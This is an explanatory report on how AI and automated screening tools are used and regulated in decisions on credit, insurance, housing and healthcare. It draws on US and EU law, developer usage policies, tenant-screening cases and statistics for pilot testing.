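# AI in decisions on credit, insurance, housing and healthcare: approval, accountability and explanation

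## What is a high-impact decision, and where does AI enter it?

A high-impact decision is a decision about a particular person that materially affects their access to credit, insurance, housing or healthcare, or the terms they are offered. Examples include refusing a mortgage, cutting a credit limit, pricing an insurance policy, rejecting a claim, turning down a tenant and setting a patient's place on a waiting list. Some laws call these "consequential decisions" and also include decisions about jobs, education and public benefits. This report covers only credit, insurance, housing and healthcare, and mainly the rules of the United States and the European Union.

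Organisations can use artificial intelligence (AI) at several points in such a decision. In most cases, an organisation collects data about the applicant, turns it into a score or recommendation, and compares the result with a cut-off. A person then makes the decision or only signs off on it. The applicant gets a notice and may appeal.

### One rental application

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a two-bedroom apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that her son Mikhail could live with her. He had suffered a brain injury in an accident the year before. *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), an opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes what happened next.

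The property manager, WinnResidential, ran a background check on Mikhail through CrimSAFE, a product of the screening company CoreLogic. The check searched CoreLogic's database, which holds criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions. CrimSAFE then produced a "lease decision" from his credit score and criminal history. WinnResidential set the cut-off. CrimSAFE lets each landlord choose which offences count, how serious they must be and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges.

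The on-site manager saw the words "Record(s) Found" and no details, although WinnResidential's management could see more. The report included an instruction to verify that the records applied to the applicant. WinnResidential refused Mikhail and sent a letter, but the Arroyos never received it. Carmen Arroyo heard of the refusal from the on-site manager and did not learn the reason, a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, until December. By April 2017 she had confirmation that the charge no longer stood. She had also filed a complaint with Connecticut's human rights commission, which held a hearing on 13 June. Ten days later WinnResidential let Mikhail move in, 14 months after refusing him.

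CrimSAFE is a filter that applies fixed rules, and many people would not call it AI. More recent products do the same job with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes both kinds in *Rental Housing* (2025). The decision follows the same path with either kind, and AI can be used at every step.

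| Step | What AI can do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gather records, check the applicant's statements, flag forged pay stubs | It attaches another person's record to the applicant |
| Score or recommendation | Predict how the applicant will behave, or advise for or against | The score hides an error in the data beneath it |
| Cut-off | Apply the organisation's line to every applicant at once | The line catches cases that nobody had in mind |
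| Human decision | Summarise the file, or issue the decision with no person involved | The summary omits the fact that would have changed the result |
| Notice | Draft the letter | The letter gives reasons that did not drive the decision |
| Appeal | Sort and summarise disputes | The same tool, run on the same data, gives the same answer |

### Who is who

WinnResidential was the deployer, the organisation that uses a system to make or inform decisions. CoreLogic was the developer, the organisation that builds or supplies the system, which EU lawmakers call the "provider". The refusal was an adverse action, a term that covers any refusal, cancellation or materially worse offer that triggers a legal duty to notify the person. A landlord can take adverse action even when accepting a renter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, tells renters in *Review your rental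 background check* that landlords must also disclose when a report led to a higher deposit.

Colorado and California use a broader term than AI, automated decision-making technology (ADMT), for software that processes personal data to make or inform decisions about people. The definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers scores, rankings, classifications and recommendations regardless of the method that produced them, so it can apparently include filters with fixed rules as well as trained models. That seems sensible, because the effect on Mikhail Arroyo was the same whichever kind of system had stopped his application.

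### Systems that score, systems that write, systems that act

A predictive model estimates the likelihood of a defined event and expresses it as a number. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a tool that uses three such models for people who seek housing services, which *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes. Each machine-learning model estimates the chance of one outcome in the 12 months after a person's assessment: a jail stay, a publicly funded hospital stay for a behavioural health crisis, or four or more publicly funded emergency-room events. Each gives a score from 1 to 20. The tool groups the three scores into bands, adds them up and converts the total to a final score from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest risk. A caseworker who sees only a final score of 7 cannot tell whether it comes mainly from the jail model or the hospital model. German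 landlords can consult a score from the credit bureau Schufa, which Kern, Stevens and colleagues treat as a housing scoring system in *Peeking Inside the Schufa Blackbox* (2023).

A language model produces text, so it can summarise a file, explain a score or recommend an outcome. The software vendor VerticalRent advertises output in this style in *AI Tenant Screening*. Its sample contains a score of 74 out of 100, a sentence about the applicant's four years of on-time rent and resolved misdemeanour from 2018, and the advice to "approve with standard deposit".

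General-purpose language models will also score an applicant on request. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) described an applicant with an income of $60,000, a credit score of 680 and no missed rent in five years, and asked for a rating from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve), with only the score returned. Such a rating differs from Allegheny's score, which anyone with the records can check against who went to jail or hospital in the following year. A rating of 80 doesn't refer to a particular event, so nobody can test it until somebody decides what it should predict.

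An agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as answer. It could order a rental applicant's background check, compare the result with the landlord's criteria and send the refusal. Each step used to involve a pause when a person might look at the file, and an agent can remove all of those pauses. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets the terms for using its Claude models, users are responsible for whatever their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems.

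Colorado's legislators and Anthropic both treat software more leniently if it only summarises or drafts, though exactly where the law draws the line is a separate matter. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a summary that mentions an eviction case but omits its dismissal can lead to a rejection without recommending one.

### When a recommendation settles the case

Screening companies argue that the landlord makes the decision, as The Lever reported in *Artificial Intelligence Is Making the Housing Crisis Worse*. WinnResidential made the same point on CoreLogic's behalf in its letter to the Arroyos, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal. Yet by its own account, WinnResidential based its decision on findings it had not looked into. In its answer to the complaint, it denied knowing "the facts behind the criminal background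 findings", because it trusted CoreLogic's reports.

The influence of a recommendation depends on how often staff depart from it. Suppose a tool wrongly recommends refusing 50 good rental applicants out of 1,000, and staff overturn one refusal in ten but are no better than chance at spotting the mistaken ones. About 45 of the 50 still lose the apartment. The organisation can truthfully say that a person made every decision, even though the tool's recommendations determined nearly all of them.

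For *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025), the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 400 landlords in California and 100 each in Georgia and North Carolina. Sixty per cent received screening reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation, and 36.5% followed the recommendation without further review. The second figure is a share of all respondents, including the 40% who received no such report, so the rate among landlords who had a recommendation to follow may well be higher. Landlords with one to four units deferred to the recommendation somewhat more often than those with more units (38.9% against 33.5%). The samples are small and the answers self-reported, and TechEquity calls for more research before anyone relies on the Georgia and North Carolina figures. The results are consistent with Wonyoung So's *Which Information Matters?* (2022), an experiment with simulated reports in which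 landlords showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

Product design can push in the same direction. According to the CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022), the screening company SafeRent advertised its models as "eliminating reliance on judgment calls by the leasing staff". Most tools instead give a risk score or a traffic-light colour and leave the manager to interpret it, according to *Tenant Application Screening* by RICS, the surveyors' professional body. But a leasing agent who sees only "Record(s) Found" doesn't have the details needed to interpret the result.

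### Why an email is different

Unlike an employee who asks a chatbot to draft an email, a rental applicant screened by AI does not choose the tool, cannot check its output before the landlord uses it, and usually will not find out if something is wrong.

Rental applicants mostly do not know which company screens them. TechEquity also surveyed about 2,200 renters, and 3% could name the company that had assessed them. Many of them had presumably paid for the screening. The CFPB cites a national survey in which 68% of renters paid application fees, which landlords typically spend on screening. The landlord chooses the screening product, and in the CFPB's view landlords generally care more about keeping bad tenants out than about finding every good one.

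The harm can also be hard to undo. Federal law gives a screening company 30 days to correct an error in a report, and a renter in New York can easily lose an apartment in that time, according to The Real Deal's *The problem with tenant screening reports* (2022). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* describes the case of Mary Louis, who was refused an apartment on SafeRent's assessment although she had a housing voucher and a recommendation from her landlord of 17 years. She moved somewhere more expensive. SafeRent later settled a lawsuit by Louis and some 400 others for $2.275 million, but by then she had already lost the apartment. A patient waiting for an insurer to reconsider a treatment may have less time than a tenant.

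Automated systems can also repeat the same error across many decisions. A flawed rule in a popular product does damage in every building that uses it, not just in one, as a prejudiced leasing agent would. Mortgage lending is even more concentrated. According to GAO's *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025), lenders largely evaluate borrowers with systems from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. An error can follow one person, too. In its review of renters' complaints, the CFPB (2022) found people who were refused repeatedly because of the same false entry. Renters can ordinarily respond to an unreasonable landlord by trying another, but that fails when the next landlord buys the same data.

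Finally, people often cannot see the mistake. The CFPB received about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening between January 2019 and September 2022, and GAO reports that about 17,200 of them concerned inaccurate information. This count is not an error rate, and it leaves out people who never learned of a mistake. The CFPB reproduces a sample report that gives a risk score and a recommendation to reject but omits the court records behind them, so neither the landlord nor the applicant could have spotted an error in those records.

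The deployer also misses some of its own errors. When a landlord turns away a good tenant, the rent that tenant would have paid never appears in the accounts. Property managers who spoke to the CFPB had made little effort to test their criteria against tenants' later behaviour, as long as the property's overall results held steady.

### What it costs to keep AI out

None of this shows that people decide better without software. Landlords relied on crude proxies long before they had algorithms, and in the United States those proxies very often correlate with race, as *A Home for Digital Equity* notes. Two leasing agents can reach opposite decisions on the same application, and neither may record the reason. Manual review also takes time, during which a family may stay in temporary housing or a patient may go without treatment. Software at least applies the same criteria to everyone, so one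 correction to a rule fixes every later case.

Industry groups and screening companies told GAO that the tools help owners avoid non-payment and catch identity fraud. GAO found that digital tools can speed up mortgage approval. Anthropic's rules generally require a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations. Where the law allows, they waive that review for some results wholly in favour of the person affected, such as paying an insurance claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered, because review would only delay what that person asked for.

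The strength of these arguments depends on whether the tool works, which is doubtful in tenant screening. In 2022 the CFPB found no independent public evidence that screening reports reliably predict how tenants behave or that they save landlords money. Whether someone has paid rent before is surely the most relevant fact about them as a future tenant, but industry estimates suggest that only about 2% of renters have that history in their credit files. A fast, consistent tool of unknown accuracy is not obviously better than a slow, inconsistent person. To find out, an organisation would have to compare its staff's decisions on the same cases with and without the tool.

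## Which decisions need specific review before AI is used?

Few organisations can run a comparison like that for every use of AI, so they need a way to choose which uses require one. A workable rule is that a use needs its own review, before it is applied to a real case, if the output could lead to a refusal, a cancellation or worse terms for a particular person in credit, insurance, housing or healthcare. This applies even when an employee makes the final decision.

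This rule draws on five texts and does not appear in any single law. The texts are the usage policies of the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which lists the uses the EU classes as high-risk. All five cover lending, but much of their other coverage differs.

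### Five texts and their reach

| Text | Applies from | Credit | Insurance | Housing | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | 12 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's policy | 20 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes, but many insurers count as compliant under a separate law | Yes | Yes, but with a wide exemption for providers and health plans |
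| California | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| EU, Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Creditworthiness and credit scores | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover | Private tenancies not listed | Eligibility for public services, emergency triage |

The two developers' policies are terms of use, so they apply only to organisations that use those developers' models. A landlord using a fixed-rule filter such as CrimSAFE has no duties under either policy. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that customers who get Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services must also follow Anthropic's policy.

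Anthropic has the most detailed list of these decisions. For credit, it includes approving or denying a loan, setting its amount or rate, reducing or closing an existing credit line, and producing a score for any of those decisions. For housing, it includes ranking or rejecting applications, evictions, and foreclosures. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but one looks bigger than that for lenders. The previous year's *usage policy update* presented these requirements as rules for "high-risk consumer-facing use cases", whereas the current policy also covers a recommendation that only the lender's own staff will see.

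California's regulations leave out many small organisations. They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information, according to *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's (2026) column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Most landlords with one to four units presumably fall below all three thresholds. Colorado has no size threshold and includes nonprofits.

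Exemptions make Colorado's list narrower in practice than it appears. The act treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate law on insurers' algorithms and outside data. It also exempts medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration and most organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, though those organisations must give patients a general notice that they use such technology. The act's main duties will therefore often not apply when a health insurer refuses to cover treatment, which is one of the most serious decisions.

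Annex III of the EU AI Act does not mention private tenancies, so software that ranks renters on their references and past addresses is not high-risk simply because it is used for renting. Annex III does cover credit scoring, so software that produces a score like Schufa's would be high-risk, even when the person consulting the score is a landlord. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, and a deployer with a borderline case should check the latest version.

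The texts also differ on changes in price and terms. California's regulations concern the "provision or denial" of a service, so a higher interest rate on an approved loan may not count. In Colorado, it counts if the terms are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. Anthropic includes any decision on a loan's rate, however small the difference.

### When a recommendation is enough

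Anthropic's review requirement applies to recommendations. If Claude advises a lender to refuse an applicant, a qualified person must review the advice before the lender acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI played a part. Under EU law, a system intended to evaluate creditworthiness is high-risk because of that purpose, whether a bank follows its scores automatically or only shows them to a loan officer.

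OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule applies to the action that follows the AI's output, and a recommendation that somebody reviews does not breach it. But OpenAI does not define review, so a customer could argue that a glance at the screen is enough. A separate clause, which may matter more to anyone who scores people, prohibits evaluating or classifying individuals on their social behaviour or personal traits, even with human review. A tenant score based on payment history might be acceptable, but one based on an applicant's social media posts would not be.

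In Colorado, a tool can be ADMT if its output helps "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person, though the act's duties begin only when the output materially influences the decision. California's definition is much narrower and covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

### Whether a human reviewer takes a system out of scope

In California, human review can exempt a business from giving applicants the notices and opt-outs that the rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) would otherwise require. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision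 based on that analysis.

This gives businesses a reason to pay for proper review. The test is stricter than it may look, and WinnResidential's on-site manager, who could not see the records, would surely have failed it. The weakness is that each business judges for itself whether its reviewers pass, and an applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to ask whether they do.

Colorado's AI act has no general exclusion for decisions with human review, according to *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen. A company might still argue that its staff examine every case so independently that the software doesn't materially influence the result. ZwillGen expects the outcome to depend on how the review works in practice.

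To "materially influence" a decision under the statute, an output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. Colorado's earlier 2024 act would have covered an output that was merely capable of altering the outcome. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, still considers the new threshold far lower than California's and asked Colorado to tighten it.

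It is hard to prove that a tool affected the outcome in a single case, because nobody knows what the reviewer would have decided without it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) therefore proposed two possible standards in August 2026. Each would presume material influence in certain circumstances and let the deployer rebut the presumption. They differed mainly in how hard that would be, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

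The department chose the more lenient standard for its interim draft of 6 October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) describes and criticises that draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is "consistent with the outcome". A deployer can rebut this presumption by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information or consistently applied a hard cut-off.

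Crenshaw objects that the draft confuses correlation with causation and penalises accuracy. Suppose a tool recommends refusing 100 applicants, and a careful reviewer would have refused 90 of them anyway. The presumption covers all 90, although the tool changed none of those results. Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. But a careful reviewer and one who approves everything unread can leave identical records, and only the deployer can tell them apart, so it seems fair to ask the deployer for evidence. One simple way to produce it is to have reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the tool's output.

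The EU is stricter with deployers than California is. Its AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a system with oversight is still classed as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their finances, health or reliability. A credit-scoring model does this, so it remains high-risk even if people check its results.

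### Summaries, fraud checks and fixed formulas

Anthropic excludes internal summaries and analysis that are not "the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered". Colorado excludes tools that only summarise, organise or present information for a person, provided they do not produce a score, prediction or other inference that materially influences the decision. For example, "The applicant missed payments in March and April" is a summary, but "The applicant shows signs of financial stress" is an inference and could bring the tool within Colorado's act if the underwriter relies on it. Anthropic's wording appears looser, since the second sentence might count as analysis that falls short of a recommendation.

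The law treats fraud checks more leniently than their consequences justify. Colorado excludes technology used for fraud prevention and identity verification, and Annex III makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Yet a renter whose genuine pay stub is marked as forged by the software loses the apartment just as a renter with a low score does, and may have more trouble correcting the error. Anthropic does not list fraud checks among its exclusions, so a flag that amounts to advice to reject an application would need review. That seems the better internal rule for an organisation.

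The sources also differ on fixed formulas. Anthropic excludes cases where the model applies a fixed rule and "exercises no judgment about the individual". The EU's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Colorado's act is less clear. It exempts calculators, and also spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning, but not fixed rules in general. Crenshaw asked the department to confirm that the act doesn't cover simple "if-then" cut-offs, which suggests that businesses do not think the draft settles the point.

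Formulas can reasonably be treated differently because they are readable and consistent. Anyone can read a rule that rejects applicants who earn less than three times the rent, and it always gives the same answer. An organisation can therefore review the rule once, before using it, and examine which applicants it would exclude. Checking each calculation afterwards would add little. The rule still needs this review because it can exclude a retired applicant with large savings and a small pension.

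Colorado's act excludes software that provides consumers with information or generates content in natural language if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. ZwillGen concludes that most general-purpose chatbots will fall outside the act if companies configure and govern them properly. But Anthropic and OpenAI both allow their models to be used in these decisions with human review. The developer's policy may therefore not meet the condition, and an employer that wants to rely on the exclusion should probably write its own ban. Once a leasing agent pastes an application into the chatbot and asks whom to choose, the employer has a covered use that it never approved.

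### When the answer is yes

Where the law allows, Anthropic waives prior human review for "wholly favorable" results in four kinds of decision: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage or prior authorization for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme, and granting or continuing a public benefit. Other requirements still apply, including telling the person that AI was involved.

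Partial approvals, reduced amounts and approvals with conditions still need review. An insurer that pays $6,000 of a $10,000 claim has also refused $4,000. If partial approvals were exempt, an insurer could avoid review by having its software approve a token sum every time.

Colorado's law makes a similar distinction in the rights it gives consumers. Whatever the result, they can see a notice that the deployer uses automated decision-making technology, but they have the right to an explanation, to correct data and to ask for reconsideration only after an adverse outcome. OpenAI's human review requirement has no exception for favorable decisions, so an insurer that uses an OpenAI model to pay claims automatically would apparently need human review if the payments materially affect people's interests.

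Anthropic treats refusals and approvals differently because mistakes in each harm different parties. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the loss falls on a person who may be unable to absorb it, whereas if it wrongly pays one, it loses its own money and so has good reason to look for the error. Reviewing approvals also delays them and takes up time that staff could spend on proposed refusals.

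Wrong approvals still cost money. Suppose an insurer's software recommends paying 8,500 claims a month, averaging $2,000 each, and 2% of those recommendations are wrong. The mistakes cost $340,000 a month. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes per claim and costs $60 an hour, checking every claim costs $170,000, so reviewers must catch half the errors for the insurer to break even. The insurer would do better to check the largest and most unusual claims before payment and a random sample afterwards. Other policyholders eventually pay for the errors that get through, so the insurer is not the only one affected.

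The argument for exempting approvals is weaker where approval can hurt the person approved. A borrower who gets an unaffordable loan can end up in default or lose a home. This may be why Anthropic leaves loans and tenancies off its list of exemptions, although the policy gives no reason. Accepting one applicant for an apartment also means turning away the others. The same is true of a healthcare programme with limited places, which makes "granting eligibility" the most doubtful of the four exemptions. If a clinic has 20 places and 60 suitable patients, each automatic approval takes a place that another patient might need more.

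Automatic approval can also produce unequal delays. Suppose software immediately pays 90% of valid claims from one group of customers and 70% from another, and sends the rest to staff, who eventually pay them all. No valid claim is refused, but customers in the second group are three times as likely to wait. An insurer that examines only its refusals would miss this difference, so insurers should also monitor waiting times. With that precaution, the exemption for insurance claims looks sound.

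### Eight tasks

The classifications below apply the rule from the start of this section. "Review" means approving a use of AI before it begins, which is separate from checking individual cases.

| Task | Specific review first? | Why, and where the texts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a loan file for an underwriter | No, if it gives no score, advice or inference | Anthropic and Colorado exclude summaries; the EU may exempt preparatory work that involves no profiling |
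| Rank rental applicants for a manager | Yes | Anthropic names ranking; California's rules drop out if the manager's involvement passes the three-part test |
| Pay an insurance claim in full | Yes, but staff need not check every payment | Anthropic waives the check on each case; OpenAI has no such waiver |
| Cut a customer's credit limit | Yes | Anthropic covers any reduction; in Colorado the cut must materially restrict access |
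| Flag a pay stub as forged | Yes, if the flag can stop the application | Colorado excludes fraud prevention; Anthropic has no such exclusion |
| Reject applicants who earn under three times the rent | Yes, once for the rule itself | Anthropic excludes fixed rules; Colorado may not |
| Approve 6 of 12 requested physiotherapy sessions | Yes | A partial approval is also a partial refusal |
| Draft a letter after an underwriter has refused a loan | No, if the underwriter supplies the reasons | Colorado excludes the communication of decisions; Anthropic excludes carrying out a decision already made |

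Whether a tool needs specific review can change with how people use it, even if the software stays the same. A bank might introduce a tool to summarise loan files, and its underwriters might then start asking it which applicants look risky. The tool is then making recommendations, so its original classification no longer applies.

### Moving dates and federal opposition

Colorado passed its first AI act in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. The earlier act would have required risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, and imposed a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. According to ZwillGen, the new one drops all three, though existing anti-discrimination law still applies. The new act sets out companies' duties to applicants but does not require them to assess a system's impact, so a system will be reviewed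 before use only if the organisation chooses to do so or another law requires it.

The new act covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation in most cases. The detailed rules were still in draft at a public hearing on 26 October 2026, where consumer groups including EPIC wanted stronger rules. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' duties. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EU lawmakers postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

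Opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them at the federal level. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name in the executive order, which cannot repeal a state law by itself.

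Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act in April 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended as a result. A company would be unwise to rely on the suspension, since Colorado has now replaced the act that xAI challenged, and the October draft rules kept the 1 January start date. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected Colorado's and California's rules to take effect on 1 January.

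## What can be tested under ordinary experimentation rules?

An organisation can usually test a high-impact tool under privacy law and its ordinary rules for trying AI, as long as nobody who decides a live case sees the output. It can learn a lot by running the tool on old files or alongside current work. Once a loan officer reads the tool's advice about a current applicant, the lender is using AI in a high-impact decision, even if it calls the test a pilot.

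### What staff rules protect

Employers usually tell staff which AI tools they may use, what data they may enter, and that they must check the output themselves. The researchers Nick van der Meulen and Barbara Wixom describe two such employers in MIT Sloan's *What leaders should know about ‘bring your own AI’*. One lets staff enter publicly available information in prompts but bars personal, strategic and proprietary data, and sends anyone who is unsure to its AI governance team. The other, the animal health company Zoetis, has an internal app store where employees can apply for licences to AI tools and read the company's policies. Van der Meulen warns against banning tools outright, because staff would switch to personal devices and hidden accounts.

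The two researchers are concerned about data loss, leaks of intellectual property, copyright violations and security breaches, which mostly harm the employer. The ban on entering personal data protects customers' privacy but does not make decisions about them more accurate.

A loan officer could enter an applicant's income, debts and missed payments into an approved chatbot, leave out the name, and ask whether to lend. If the officer reads the answer carefully, finds it sensible and refuses the loan, they have followed every rule, even though nobody has tested whether the chatbot can predict repayment. A writer can check a chatbot's email by reading it, because they know what it should say, but nobody can tell from reading a prediction whether it is right.

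An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets stricter rules for US federal agencies' use of high-impact AI, including testing before use and an impact assessment. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. Where possible, the agency must also notify the people affected and let them choose whether to take part. A short trial limits the agency's exposure, but wrongly losing a benefit during one harms a person as much as losing it after a full launch.

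### One lending tool, four stages

A lender might have a tool that reads personal loan applications and recommends approving or refusing each one. A cautious lender would first test it on closed files, say 5,000 applications from two years ago, and compare its recommendations with what happened. No applicant can lose a loan at this stage, and the lender can find crude faults at little expense, such as a tool that misreads self-employed people's income. The main weakness is that only approved applicants have a repayment record, so if the tool recommends approving someone the lender refused, nobody knows whether that person would have paid. The files may also contain information added after the decision, such as a note about debt collection, that reveals whether the borrower repaid.

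Privacy law applies even to tests on old files, because they still hold personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the lender needs a legal basis for the test, may use only the data it needs, and must have a contract with any vendor that processes the data on its behalf. It will often have to assess the risks in writing before it starts. In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act restricts how lenders share customers' financial information and requires them to keep it secure. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows lenders to obtain credit reports only for certain purposes, so ordering new reports just to test a model is risky. Removing names helps, but an exact income, a postcode and a payment history may still identify someone.

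The next step is shadow mode, in which the lender runs the tool on live applications but withholds the output from the people deciding them. This tests the tool on current applicants and the messy documents they actually send. The separation fails if an underwriter can open the tool's log. The lender should also decide in advance what to do when the output reveals an obvious mistake by staff, such as a refusal based on someone else's debts. Ignoring the mistake seems wrong. One option is for someone outside the lending team to check such cases after the decision, reopen those where staff erred, and record that the tool affected the outcome.

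Shadow mode cannot show how staff will react to the tool's advice, so in the third stage they see it. The tool can then influence decisions about applicants. Colorado's material-influence test takes no account of the number of applicants or the length of the trial. The lender must give notice before it uses the tool in this way, although a prominent public notice is enough. If it refuses an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it in plain language. Colorado's definition of a developer excludes people who develop and use a tool solely for research, but only if the research does not involve using the tool in a consequential decision.

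In the fourth and last stage, the tool decides live cases by itself. GDPR generally bars solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. The important change for applicants comes a stage earlier, when staff begin to see the tool's advice, although many organisations think the experiment ends and real use begins only at the fourth stage.

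### What a small pilot cannot prove

Suppose the lender runs 300 applications through the third stage and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean cases in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So, by the usual 95% standard, the test can't rule out an error rate of up to about 1%. Statisticians call the general form of this the "rule of three", which says that after *n* cases with no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

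| Cases with no serious error | True error rate still possible | Errors that would mean in 50,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 5,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 50 |

The rule works only if the pilot cases resemble later ones and somebody notices every error, and neither is safe to assume. If reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, 300 cases with no reported serious errors are consistent with a true rate of 2%. A pilot in one branch with volunteer staff may also have easier cases and more careful reviewers than the full launch.

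Comparing approval rates between groups takes more people than most pilots include. To detect a difference between 60% and 70%, a lender needs roughly 350 applicants in each group, and even then it would miss a real gap one time in five. To detect a difference between 65% and 70%, it needs nearly 1,400 in each group. If one group makes up a tenth of applicants, finding 350 of its members means processing about 3,500 applications. A pilot of 300 applicants would include only about 30 of them, and an observed approval rate of 60% among 30 people is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 78%.

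A three-month pilot can't measure defaults in the second year of a loan, however many people take part. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the cases from before the update are weaker evidence about the version the lender will go on to use.

A small pilot is still worth running. It can reveal that staff misread the scores, that the tool fails on scanned documents or that a notice never goes out. A single serious error in 300 cases is a good reason to stop, but a clean result does not prove that the tool is safe. The next section, on the approval file, covers how much evidence an approver should demand.

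### Legal routes to a live trial

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one for AI. Lawmakers have postponed the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary of the amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Under Article 57, a developer that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but remains liable for harm to others. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for projects in areas of public interest such as health, transport and public services, so an ordinary consumer loan does not seem to qualify.

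Articles 60 and 61 allow real-world testing outside the sandbox for systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. The developer must submit a test plan to the national authority and get its approval. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, which they can withdraw at any time without penalty, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. The Act defines real-world testing broadly enough that it might include shadow mode on live applications, so a lender in the EU should get advice before assuming that it doesn't. According to Cuatrecasas, the new Article 60a concerns AI in certain regulated products, so it will not help lenders.

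Consent is a safeguard, but a loan applicant who urgently needs money may agree to anything, so the lender has to offer an ordinary application route that is just as fast. People who agree may also differ from those who decline, which makes the results harder to apply to everyone else.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority runs a scheme called AI Live Testing, which gives firms regulatory and technical support while they test AI in real markets. Its first participants, in late 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Participating firms remain subject to the regulator's rules.

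American lenders lost their federal sandbox on 12 May 2025, when the CFPB withdrew its policies on sandbox approvals and no-action letters. Both policies, listed in Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, were only four months old. A no-action letter told a company that the bureau did not intend to take enforcement action over a particular product. The online lender Upstart held one for its machine-learning model from 2017 to 2022, under an earlier version of the policy. The bureau described the 2025 withdrawals as "not necessarily final", so a lender planning a trial should ask the bureau whether a new policy has replaced them.

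Several states run their own sandboxes. The law firm Hooper Lundy names Arizona, Delaware and Texas. Utah also has one, which is open to companies from any industry. But a state can suspend only its own rules, so federal credit law would still require a Utah lender with a sandbox agreement to give its reasons for refusing credit.

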